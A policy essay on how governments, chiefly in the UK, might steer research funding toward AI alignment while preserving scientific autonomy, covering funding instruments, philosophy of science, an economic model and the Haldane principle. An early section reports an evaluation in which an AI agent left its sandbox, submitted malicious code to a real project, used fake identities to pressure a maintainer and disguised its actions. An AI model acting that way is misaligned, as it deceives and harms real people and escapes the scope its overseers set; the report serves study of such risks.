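# Steering public research toward AI alignment while protecting scientific autonomy

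## What is being steered, and by whom?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the UK government similarly described the aim as systems that "reliably act as we intend them to". Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and, since late 2023, in government.

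Governments in the UK and the US want more AI alignment research, which raises an old problem in science policy. The researchers best able to do the work have their own views about what is worth working on, and a funder that overrides those views may get the topic it asked for but lose the judgement it was paying for. Steering is a funder's deliberate effort to move researchers onto problems they would not otherwise have chosen. It is therefore in tension with scientific autonomy, which is researchers' freedom to choose problems and methods, reach their own conclusions and publish them. The strength of that tension depends a good deal on how the money reaches researchers.

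### What misalignment looks like

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, was testing how well AI agents could attack computer networks. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running commands as it goes. Each agent had to solve a puzzle on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data.

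One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, looked outside the simulation for a way through. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent submitted malicious code to a real, public software project, researched the project's maintainers, and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

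AISI wanted the agent to solve the puzzle inside the simulation, but the agent pursued the solution by means AISI would never have approved. Researchers call this gap between intent and behaviour misalignment. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all in 10 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered the Mythos sequence its clearest example so far of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

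AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents were not the products the public can buy. In some runs a faulty prompt made the puzzle appear to have no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish whether the agent took its targets for real people or for characters in an exercise.

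### The case for public money, and the case against

Companies have a commercial incentive to align their models, since few customers want an agent that forges identities. The argument for public funding concerns alignment work that companies don't have this incentive to do.

Suppose a company finds a training method that keeps models honest at levels of ability nobody has yet reached. If it publishes the method, rivals can use it for free, and if it keeps the method secret, no one else's models benefit. Either way, the company captures only a fraction of the discovery's value, so one would expect it to invest too little in searching for such methods. This is the standard economic argument for funding basic science, and it applies fairly well to alignment. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a related point when OpenAI put £5.6 million into AISI's grant fund, the Alignment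 Project, saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

Commercial deadlines also discourage research that is useful only if models become superhuman, because it does little for the next release. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its AI Forge programme on similar reasoning. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), many of the AI problems that matter most for national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the leading companies do hardly any theoretical work on alignment. Irving attributed this less to neglect than to decades of machine learning, which have taught these companies that experiments get results. Irving also thinks the training methods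 that work for alignment may turn out slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and a company racing its competitors will struggle to adopt them.

A company that finds its own safety method likely to fail must choose between publishing a warning about its product and keeping quiet. Companies have been more open than a cynic would predict. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported incidents with their own agents, and one of the field's most awkward results came from OpenAI. Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes there to test "debate", a proposed safeguard in which two parties argue opposite sides and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. In tests with human debaters and physics problems, Barnes found and fixed several flaws, but she could not stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument so complicated that neither side could locate the error in it. Irving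 says nobody has a good solution yet.

That episode supports the opposing argument that the leading companies already do the most relevant work. They train the models closest to the ones people worry about and can test ideas on them directly. Outsiders see little of how a company trains its systems, and Irving accepts that a company would have to replicate and tune outside researchers' findings itself. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that even AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A university group with a grant has even less access. Anyone who thinks alignment is mostly a matter of careful engineering on frontier models could reasonably conclude that publicly funded research will be less relevant than the companies' own.

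Irving replies that the companies already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit, though Irving thinks the result would probably be bad if they all left at once. Irving has a stake in this argument, having cofounded Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant. But the argument holds even if the companies are doing good work, provided that outside researchers do something different. It would be hard to defend spending public money on smaller copies of the companies' own experiments, and DARPA (2026) promised to complement commercial efforts, not duplicate them. A government that accepts this argument for funding outside research therefore also accepts some case for steering it.

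### Three instruments

An ARPA-style agency, such as DARPA (the original) or the UK's more recent Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives most of the choice to one person. This programme director (programme manager at DARPA) is an expert on a fixed term who writes down a goal, wins the agency's backing for it and picks the teams. Outside reviewers may advise, but they do not decide. The agency pays out the money in stages, and the director can stop a project that isn't making progress and spend its budget elsewhere. The agency expects a fair number of projects to fail, at taxpayers' expense.

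Peer-review councils, such as the research councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), spread the choice across many people. Applicants choose the topic in an open call, and the council chooses it in a directed call. Other researchers score the proposals, and the council funds them roughly in rank order until the budget runs out. British ministers stay out of that ranking under the Haldane principle, a convention, now partly in statute, that leaves decisions on individual proposals to researchers. The grant pays for the work before anyone knows the result, so if an honest project fails, the public has still paid for it, and the researcher loses time and perhaps some standing in the next round.

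A challenge prize pays for research after it succeeds rather than before it starts. The funder publishes a target and a sum of money, anyone may try by any method, and the judges pay whoever meets the target first or best. Nobody has to pick promising people in advance. If every entrant fails, the funder keeps the prize money and pays only for running the contest, while the entrants absorb their own losses. That suits firms with capital and academics with secure salaries better than doctoral students.

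A prize fully specifies the problem but lets researchers choose the method. An open call lets applicants choose both, within the limits of what reviewers will accept. A programme director can specify as much or as little as seems wise. Each approach depends on something that alignment research is short of. A prize needs a target that someone can write down, an open call needs reviewers who broadly agree on what good work looks like, and a programme director needs a way to tell halfway through whether a project is succeeding.

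### Why alignment is awkward to fund

Alignment research has no agreed measure of success, whereas a malaria programme can count infections. Alignment researchers want to know how systems that do not exist yet will behave, and a good score on current models may reveal little about that. Irving gives the example of a Go program that is trained for long enough against one weak opponent to learn moves that beat that opponent but lose badly to a strong one. Applicants could easily tailor their work to a funder's benchmark in the same way. Counting failures is also difficult. AISI listed 19 actions in July 2026 but could not say how likely such behaviour was in other settings, and a model that behaved well only because it recognised a test would get a perfect score.

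Researchers also disagree deeply about the approach. Irving and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei believed that a model trained on good behaviour will keep behaving well as it scales up. Irving expects some kind of break once models pass human level, because none of the training data comes from beyond that level. He cites Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot of about 2022, which had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When its developers then trained it on poetry, it wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones generalise better. Irving thought that might be so but would not rely on it as much as the companies do.

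Much of the funding question depends on this dispute. If Amodei is right, the most useful work is training and testing on frontier models, which the companies can do better than anyone. If Irving is right, the neglected work is theory, along with small experiments that imitate the superhuman case. Resolution has responded by diversifying across six areas, including learning theory, complexity theory and philosophy. A review panel drawn entirely from one side could, in good faith, give the other side's proposals lower scores.

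Alignment research also overlaps with research that makes AI more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI systems. In this technique, people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. It later helped turn raw language models into commercial chatbots. Something similar may be happening with "scalable oversight", the study of how models can help supervise themselves as their work becomes too hard for people to check. Irving believes, without inside knowledge, that companies already train models against their own critiques to improve them at tasks with no checkable answer. Public funders do not always see this overlap as a problem. Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF, DARPA's partner in AI Forge, expected that programme to "propel advancements in AI capabilities". A funder mainly worried about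 loss of control might be less pleased, since its grants could speed up development of the systems it fears or pay for work a company would have done anyway.

The last difficulty is that AI can advance faster than grant-funded research. The UK announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 and awarded its first grants in February 2026. Five months later AISI caught an agent in a kind of goal-directed deception that, it said, had been largely theoretical until recently. Anyone with a grant to find out whether models could do this at all would have seen the question answered in the news within the first year. AISI itself was too slow to revisit its judgement, made with earlier models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk. By October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was warning that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices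 used to manage risk, and that risks now emerged while companies were still developing their models.

DARPA plans to revisit AI Forge's list of research challenges every six months, which is less time than the Alignment Project took to get from launch to first awards. Even that may be slow if AI advances as quickly as Irving expects. He described the models of June 2026 as "incredibly good at software engineering", and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is most likely two to three years away, but says it could take ten. If the shorter forecast is right, a doctoral student who starts now may finish after superintelligence arrives.

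### How much money there is

Few funders report spending on alignment alone. Most use the wider category of AI safety, which also covers misuse and policy. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) counted about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest donor. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers, put the organisation's AI safety giving for 2025 at $400 million. The two figures cover different categories of spending, so comparing them doesn't show whether funding grew.

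AISI's budget has the same problem, because the institute also tests models for cyber and biological misuse. It received £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. For comparison, UKRI has committed £1.6 billion over four years to AI of every kind, according to the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026). Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) put the annual figure at almost £400 million by 2030.

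| Funder or programme | Amount | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | over £27m | February 2026 | Alignment; over 60 projects, up to £1m each; partly private money | The Alignment Project |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | Announced 2024 | One programme | Transformer |
| AISI | £240m, then a further £120m | June 2025; October 2026 | The whole institute | Civil Service World; Hürriyet Daily News |
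| Open Philanthropy | about $12m | 2024 | Technical alignment and oversight | Transformer |
| Coefficient Giving | $400m; $1bn expected | 2025; 2026 | AI safety broadly | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| Eleven philanthropic funders, including Coefficient | about $550m; about $1.8bn expected | 2025; 2026 | AI safety broadly; rough estimates with some double counting | Sum of figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* |
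| UKRI | £1.6bn | 2026 to 2030 | AI of every kind, apart from AI work inside other UKRI budgets | *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* |

The Alignment Project's first round comes to less than 2% of UKRI's four-year sum for AI, and companies and foundations supplied part of it. If the estimates are roughly right, private donors will give about £1.3 billion to AI safety in 2026 alone, compared with UKRI's £1.6 billion for all of AI over four years. The case for public funding therefore rests less on a shortage of money and more on what donors and companies may be unable to supply, such as independence from both. Private funders also steer research, so the tension is not only between ministers and scientists. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, and its 70 or so AI safety staff probably have more say over what the field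 works on than any minister does.

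## What does scientific autonomy protect, and what is it worth?

Scientific autonomy consists of five freedoms: to choose a problem, to choose a method, to choose collaborators, to reach one's own conclusion, and to decide whether to publish it. A funder can restrict one of these without restricting the others. Arguments about steering tend to stall when one side is defending the freedom to reach a conclusion and the other only wants to influence the choice of problem.

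Suppose AISI's Alignment Project offered a university group £500,000 to work on the tangled-argument flaw that Beth Barnes found in debate. The call sets the problem, but the group can choose its method, such as a proof in complexity theory, tests with human judges, or training small models against each other. It can hire whom it likes. It can conclude that nobody will ever repair the flaw and that the field should drop debate, and it can publish that conclusion as soon as the paper is ready. The group has voluntarily given up its choice of problem for the length of one grant.

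The terms of a grant could take away the other four freedoms. A milestone that requires a working prototype after a year prevents a group from pursuing a proof instead. A compulsory company partner limits the choice of collaborators. If renewal depends on progress towards a safeguard, a group could lose its funding for finding that none exists, and if the funder must approve papers, it can suppress that finding. Some restrictions may be reasonable, since a paper explaining how to defeat a monitoring system might deserve a delay, but a funder should have to justify each one separately.

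### Polanyi's jigsaw

The best-known argument against central direction of research comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*. Suppose several helpers have to finish a giant jigsaw as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces to work on alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a complete duplicate set, the team will do little better than its best member. They speed up only when they work in sight of one another, so that each time someone fits a piece, the others can see which moves it makes possible.

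Scientists do the same thing through published results. Each one knows a small part of the field well and adjusts to what the others have just found. A director at the centre would have to guide everyone using only one person's knowledge, so the whole group would be no more effective than that person. Polanyi compared the process to a market, in which prices carry information that no planner has.

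Polanyi supported this with two stories from 1945. In January he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC radio panel, and neither could think of a technical use for relativity, which was by then forty years old. Within months there was one, the atomic bomb. That summer the University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and thought it vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, including one in analytical chemistry. Polanyi was professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, and nobody there ever mentioned the proposal to him.

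The relativity story is good evidence that nobody can foresee the uses of basic physics. The Royal Society story is weaker evidence, because it comes from a participant who opposed the exercise from the start and mostly shows that universities can ignore a circular letter.

Polanyi's jigsaw analogy also proves less than he wanted. In it, someone else chose the puzzle and wanted it finished quickly. The helpers need to choose their own next move and see what the others have done, which in science means freedom over method, collaborators and publication. Polanyi would reply that scientists don't know in advance what the finished picture looks like, so choosing the puzzle and choosing the next piece are the same act. That is convincing for Einstein but less so for the debate grant, because a funder can describe the flaw precisely without knowing how to repair it.

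Polanyi thought grants should follow scientific opinion towards the most promising people and subjects, rather than let scientists simply please themselves, and he accepted that this would sometimes suppress original work. Scientific opinion holds together because specialists can judge their neighbours' work, and those neighbours can judge the work next to theirs. Alignment researchers are divided, so they have less of this shared judgement to rely on. Many also work in companies that need not publish, which can keep other researchers from seeing their results and responding to them. A government that took Polanyi seriously might therefore start by paying for openness.

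### Bernal, Kitcher and the deadline

Polanyi was arguing against a movement whose leading thinker was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), Bernal argued that uncoordinated research wasted effort and neglected human needs, and that a flexible plan, drawn up with scientists, could do better. He took the Soviet Union as evidence that planning worked. Polanyi pointed out that the Soviets had stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. Bernal weakened the case for planning by defending Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose theories displaced genetics there.

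The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended a more modest form of public control in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argues that nature doesn't rank questions by importance, because what is worth knowing depends partly on what people care about. Ideally, then, representatives of the public would first learn what the experts know, then listen to one another's needs and agree on priorities. In terms of the five freedoms, his argument gives the public a say in which problems scientists study but not in what they conclude.

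A possible deadline is a problem for all three. Alignment may have to be solved before superintelligence arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. Mutual adjustment doesn't guarantee results by any particular date. Polanyi allowed that in emergencies scientists "willingly apply their gifts to tasks of public interest", but that describes a war, when everyone can see the emergency. Researchers who expect superintelligence in thirty years, or never, will not volunteer because they don't see one.

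Bernal's side can point to the Manhattan Project, which produced a weapon in about three years, but the project began after Otto Hahn's unplanned discovery of fission, when physicists broadly agreed on what they had to build. Alignment researchers have no such agreement, and a planner who backs the wrong approach under a short deadline has no time to try another.

Kitcher's deliberation would be slow, and no country runs anything like it. But it sensibly leaves the public to decide how much to spend on insurance against the early arrival of advanced AI, and researchers to judge whether debate works as an alignment method. His position seems the most defensible of the three for alignment, though a funder couldn't use it to judge how much direction is too much.

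### When should scientists keep control?

Polanyi's argument has the same gap. According to *Why Academic Freedom?* (2010), a post on the academic blog Organizations and Markets, it lacks "cutting power" against officials who want to intervene only slightly. The post points instead to an economic model in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008), which treats research as a chain of stages that pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does nothing for the project.

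Scientists find out which strategy they prefer only after they start, and with probability α they prefer the practical one. A scientist who is free to choose will work for a wage R. Being made to follow the less attractive strategy is a burden worth z in money. A scientist who expects an employer to insist on the practical strategy therefore asks for R + (1 − α)z. If W is the value of completing the current stage, the two arrangements are worth:

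- Free scientist: αpW − R
- Directed scientist: pW − R − (1 − α)z

Subtracting the first from the second gives (1 − α)(pW − z). Direction is therefore better when pW > z, meaning the expected value of the practical strategy exceeds the scientist's dislike of being told to follow it. W grows as a project nears its end, so in the model, freedom is better at the start of a chain and direction at the end, never the reverse.

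Take a three-stage project worth £10 million if it succeeds. Each stage has a one-in-four chance, free scientists earn £80,000 and prefer the practical strategy 90% of the time, and z is £200,000. Directed scientists then cost £100,000. Working backwards from the last stage, and using the better arrangement each time, gives these values:

| Stage | pW | Free scientist | Directed scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
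| Last | £2,500,000 | £2,170,000 | £2,400,000 |
| Middle | £600,000 | £460,000 | £500,000 |
| First | £125,000 | £32,500 | £25,000 |

At the last stage, directing the scientist is worth £230,000 more than granting freedom, because the difference in wages is small compared with the expected loss from a 10% chance that a free scientist works on something else. At the first stage, success is worth much less, so the free scientist, who accepts a lower wage, is the better choice, but only by £7,500.

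The example works only if scientists mostly choose the practical strategy without being told to. Freedom can be the better choice on a stage worth funding only if αz is greater than R. Directed scientists earn 25% more in this example, so α must be above 0.8. Below that level, freedom is better only on stages too unpromising to fund. Savings on wages are therefore a fairly fragile reason to leave scientists alone.

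Aghion and colleagues give a stronger reason for freedom when they let the alternative strategy open new lines of research. The gain from direction must then exceed z plus the expected value of the discoveries it prevents. If a scientist who follows the alternative strategy has a one-in-twenty chance of starting work worth £10 million, the threshold rises from £200,000 to £700,000. The higher threshold switches the middle stage to freedom but leaves the last stage under direction.

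Wages also affect how many people work on a problem. In the paper's eight-stage example, the best policy leaves the first three stages to autonomous scientists and gives the project a 7.8% chance of success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, it hires about two scientists for the second stage because they are expensive, and the chance falls to 4.4%. The example sets the autonomous scientists' wage at zero, which considerably favors autonomy.

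A deadline weakens the argument for autonomy based on new lines of research, since a discovery that needs ten more years is worth little if the answer has to arrive in three. That favours directing short projects that are close to completion. But the model assumes that whoever is in charge can recognise the practical strategy, and in alignment people disagree about which strategy that is. If a programme director picks the productive approach less often than researchers would by themselves, direction lowers the chance of success and raises wages at every stage.

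In the model, scientists accept lower pay only if they believe the promise of freedom. A manager who keeps the power to intervene will be tempted to use it, so scientists will demand higher pay to accept that risk. Universities can make the promise more credibly because their administrators gain little from interfering, and legal limits on ministers may work in a similar way. The model also supports small incentives. A modest bonus persuades scientists who only mildly dislike the practical strategy to adopt it and leaves the others free to refuse, whereas a bonus large enough to persuade everyone costs at least as much as directing them. A directed funding call that researchers can ignore works roughly like a modest bonus.

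### What scientists give up for freedom

The 25% pay gap in the worked example comes from real job offers. Able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing the salaries that different employers offered to the same postdoctoral biologist. Jobs that let scientists pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish paid less, by roughly 20 to 30% according to Aghion and colleagues' summary.

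Aghion and colleagues think this understates the value of freedom, since scientists who would never join a company don't collect company offers. Other evidence suggests that scientists vary widely around the average. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Those who rated their own ability highly, or had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) reports that the gap between academic and industrial pay shrinks from 28% to 13% after accounting for differences between the people who choose each.

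A funder that restricts publication could probably still fill its posts, but it would risk losing the researchers it most wants. The surveys measure how much researchers value being free to publish, but provide little evidence of how much they value choosing their own problems. Funders might find that researchers don't much mind being assigned a topic but are unwilling to sign a secrecy clause.

### Openness and the mice

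Two agreements about laboratory mice let economists study what researchers who are free to choose their own projects do when access to research tools improves. DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice. One, Cre-lox, switches a gene on or off in chosen tissues, and the other produces "Onco" mice, which are prone to cancer. DuPont imposed strict terms even on academics until the US National Institutes of Health negotiated simple, free licences for them in 1998 and 1999.

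Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, followed 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered the mice in 130 of these papers, and the rest served as a comparison group. They measured later research with each mouse by counting citations, and found that the agreements raised citations by 30% relative to the comparison group. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the paper before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had cited it before rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The slides for Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, report a similar pattern for subject matter, where new keywords rose by 26% and old ones did not rise.

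A check in the same slides makes the contrast less sharp. When the analysis allows the affected mice to have their own trend over time, the effect builds up gradually, at about 5% a year, and is almost as large for old authors and keywords as for new ones. The evidence therefore looks solid for an overall rise in research and somewhat weaker for a shift towards new lines. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version, found no fall in the creation of new mice, which is the obvious worry about weakening patents.

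This study shows that freedom to choose a problem is worth more to researchers who can get the materials. It cannot show that free scientists do better than directed ones, because its researchers chose their own problems both before and after the agreements. For an alignment researcher, the nearest equivalent of a Cre-lox mouse is a frontier model. A government that negotiated access to such models for its grant-holders would be steering research by widening their choices.

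### Sponsors and conclusions

Evidence on the freedom to reach a conclusion comes mostly from medicine. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled studies that compared drug and medical device research by source of funding. Work sponsored by the manufacturer was 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

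Neither study can fully separate influence on researchers from the sponsors' habit of backing products that were likely to succeed anyway. These sponsors also had products to sell. A government's interest is usually less direct, although a ministry that has announced an alignment programme would prefer findings that show it is working. Companies that co-fund alignment research are more like the medical sponsors.

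Lundh and colleagues found that the industry's studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. One plausible explanation is that sponsors influence the result earlier, through the choice of question. A company can make its drug much more likely to win by testing it against a weak rival, even if the paper reports the trial accurately. The debate grant could have the same problem. If AISI chose the models and judges for testing a repair as well as the flaw to work on, its choice of test could largely determine the result, even if the group reported everything honestly.

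## How far may ministers direct research under the Haldane principle?

British ministers decide how much public money goes to research and, broadly, what it is for. Under the Haldane principle, they leave researchers to choose between individual proposals. The principle emerged about half a century after the 1918 government report to which politicians usually trace it. The version now in law restrains ministers less than many researchers assume.

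### An old name for a newer idea

Richard Haldane, a Liberal politician and former war secretary, chaired a committee during the First World War on how to organise government departments. Research took up a small part of its report. The committee wanted departments to commission research for their own policies and a separate minister to oversee "general research". According to *The Haldane Principle* (Wakeham, 2009), the committee did not recommend arm's-length funding bodies, and it proposed no change to a medical research committee that had three politicians on it.

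The Haldane committee came closest to the modern principle when it said that public spending on science should not involve "close or habitual reference" to any department's administrative needs, a line Hennessy (2015) highlights in *Debate on the Haldane Principle*. That would protect researchers from a department's daily demands, but not from ministers. In *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones describes the arrangement the committee admired, in which a minister answered to Parliament for the money and a council of scientists vouched for the soundness of the proposals.

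In *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, the historian David Edgerton searched Hansard, *Nature* and JSTOR and found no Haldane principle in science policy before the 1960s. In February 1964 the Labour MP Austen Albu teased the Conservatives for their "discovery of a new scientific principle". Later that year Lord Hailsham, the Conservative formerly in charge of the research councils, invoked the principle against Labour's new Ministry of Technology. He wanted an independent council of industrialists, scientists and other eminent people to oversee industrial research, and did not mention peer review of individual proposals.

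Edgerton thinks the history has no bearing on whether the rule is a good one, which seems right. He also points out that most British research took place outside the councils, so the principle never applied to it. In Soft Machines' *UK science policy in transition*, Jones calculates that the share of government research spending controlled by the councils grew from less than 15% at the start of the 1980s to about a third by 2015. A dispute about the councils now affects a much larger part of British science than it did in Hailsham's day.

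### Rothschild's customer

The first serious challenge to the councils' independence arose over agricultural research. The Ministry of Agriculture had complained for years that the Agricultural Research Council ignored farmers' needs, and in 1970 Edward Heath's government asked Victor Rothschild to investigate. Rothschild ran the Cabinet's think tank and had coordinated research at Shell. In his 1971 report, he set out a rule for all applied research, under which a customer specifies and pays for the work and a contractor carries it out "(if he can)".

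Under Rothschild's rule, which did not apply to basic research, the customer was to be a government department. Rothschild thought that even distinguished scientists were less qualified to judge the nation's needs than the people responsible for meeting them. He dismissed Haldane's report as having little or no bearing on the 1970s. A science ministry following his rule today might commission a university group to develop a method for detecting when an AI model is lying.

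Rothschild wanted to pay for this by moving money from three councils to departments. He proposed taking 77% of the agricultural council's government grant, 50% of the environmental council's and 25% of the Medical Research Council's (MRC), and never explained the percentages, according to Parker (2016) in *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*. Davies (2018), in *Rothschild reversed*, counts more than 120 letters to The Times about the plan. Of over 400 formal responses, 58% opposed it and 26% supported it. The government went ahead in 1972 with smaller transfers, though the agricultural council still lost 53% of its budget.

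In medicine the scheme lasted less than a decade. The health department's chief scientist at first had no executive authority and relied on outside advisers, some of whom were also working researchers. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1979 that the department had "largely ceded" the customer's job of setting objectives to the MRC. Ministers returned the money, by then £13.9 million, to the MRC in April 1981. Davies attributes this more to senior medical administrators, who worked together to leave the MRC in control, than to the MRC's greater knowledge of medical research, the usual explanation, which he finds only partly convincing.

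Other departments kept the arrangement for longer, and governments still endorsed it in 1993. But departments' research budgets proved easier to cut than the councils'. Parker, who spent much of his career managing research for the agriculture and environment ministries, says the transfers were reversed long ago as departmental spending fell and council spending rose. He also thinks government scientists spent so much time managing contracts that they had too little left to advise.

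Rothschild's rule works only if the customer knows what to ask for. AISI would be a better customer than the health department of the 1970s, because it employs alignment researchers who can specify a problem and recognise a bad answer. It could reasonably order a test for one kind of deception, but nobody can yet write a specification for an aligned superintelligence.

### From promise to statute

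By 2009 Phil Willis, chairman of the Commons science committee, was calling the Haldane principle "dead and out of date" (Newman, 2009, *Abandon ‘out-of-date’ Haldane principle on research priorities*). The government instead clarified the principle in a written statement to Parliament, in which the science minister David Willetts (2010) said that decisions on individual proposals were "best taken by researchers themselves through peer review". Under the statement, ministers should decide total funding and how to divide it between the research councils, but should not set priorities within a council's budget or choose which projects or people to fund. They could ask the councils to contribute to national priorities, provided that this did not crowd out other work.

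Willetts also excluded the research budgets of government departments from the principle. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the principle does not cover grants from AISI's own budget.

The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 merged the councils into UKRI and gave ministers much clearer powers. Section 101 lets a minister attach conditions to UKRI's grant and reserve part of it for a particular council. Section 102 lets a minister direct how UKRI allocates or spends the grant, and UKRI must comply. The original Bill did not mention the Haldane principle. After criticism in the House of Lords, the government tabled amendments, listed in its *Higher Education and Research Bill Amendments Tabled Ahead of Lords Report Stage* (2017), and the principle entered the Act as section 103.

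Under that section, ministers "must have regard to" the Haldane principle when they make grants, set conditions or give directions. In English law, this means that a minister must consider the principle properly but can depart from it for a good reason. The definition is also looser than Willetts's. Decisions on individual proposals "are best taken following an evaluation of the quality and likely impact", such as peer review. The Act omits Willetts's phrase "by researchers themselves", so it does not require ministers to consider who should make the decision.

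Elsewhere in the Act, a separate rule protects Research England, the part of UKRI that pays block grants to English universities. A minister may not frame a direction about those grants in terms of particular research programmes or the selection of academic staff. The research councils have no such protection. The Haldane clause applies only to work that the research councils carry out, and not to Innovate UK, which supports companies.

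The table compares the 2010 promise with the Act, from the largest decision to the smallest.

| Decision | Who decides by convention, according to Willetts | What a minister can do under the 2017 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Total research budget | Ministers | Set a grant of any size |
| Division between councils and university block grants | Ministers, after taking advice | Fix the shares, after considering balance and UKRI's advice |
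| Large facilities and international treaties | Ministers, with advice from the councils | Direct the spending |
| Contribution to a national priority, such as AI | Ministers ask; councils design the programmes | Direct the sum, after considering Haldane |
| Topic within a council's budget, such as alignment | The council | Direct the sum, after considering Haldane |
| One approach to that topic, such as interpretability | The council | Probably direct the sum, after considering Haldane |
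| A named laboratory | The council, after peer review | No outright ban, but a court could overturn a direction that ignored Haldane |
| A single proposal | Researchers, through peer review | No outright ban, but Haldane applies most directly here |

Convention and law agree on the first three rows and diverge after that. The middle rows were disputed long before the Act. Wakeham, who chaired a review of UK physics, found no political interference in individual grants, but he found evidence that the government had made some councils' allocations conditional on joining particular programmes or working with particular partners. Some people would call that a breach of the principle, but Wakeham thought that arguing about where the line fell missed the point.

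Ministers can also apply pressure without giving a formal direction. In 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to UKRI objecting to social media posts by two members of a Research England advisory group on diversity. Kernohan's *Can the Secretary of State tell UKRI what to do* concluded that the letter was not a direction and that the Act barred her from giving one on the subject. The Act did not stop her from writing the letter. Ministers also have a role in appointing UKRI's board, and they choose the chair of each council.

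### UKRI's buckets

Until 2026 each council received an overall budget and decided how much to spend on applicants' own ideas and how much on national priorities. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, wanted that division made explicit. Since April 2026 UKRI has sorted most of its money into three "buckets" by purpose, with a fourth for the facilities, training and other support that all three need. The first-year sums come from UKRI, and the later figures come from Times Higher Education and Grove (2026), *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?*.

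| Bucket | 2026–27 | Share of the first three | By 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | £3.65bn | 50.6% | Broadly flat |
| Government and societal priorities | £1.92bn | 26.7% | £2.18bn |
| Support for innovative companies | £1.64bn | 22.7% | £1.9bn |
| Infrastructure, training and other support | £2.00bn | Not included | About £2bn |

AI gains most from the change. UKRI's budget for AI research rises by £254 million, from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30, while the whole priorities bucket grows by only £252 million. Funding for the other priorities together therefore falls slightly, even before inflation. Quantum technologies gain £34 million, so at least one other priority must lose funding.

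Researchers can apply for much less than the full amount in the curiosity bucket. The largest part, £2.26 billion, is the block grant, which universities spend as they see fit. Ben Johnson, a former ministerial adviser, called it a "massive fudge" to count the whole grant as curiosity-driven, because universities also use it for applied work, studentships and buildings. Grants for applicants' own ideas total £815 million, about 9% of UKRI's budget. UKRI put the equivalent figure for the previous year at £737 million, which suggests a rise.

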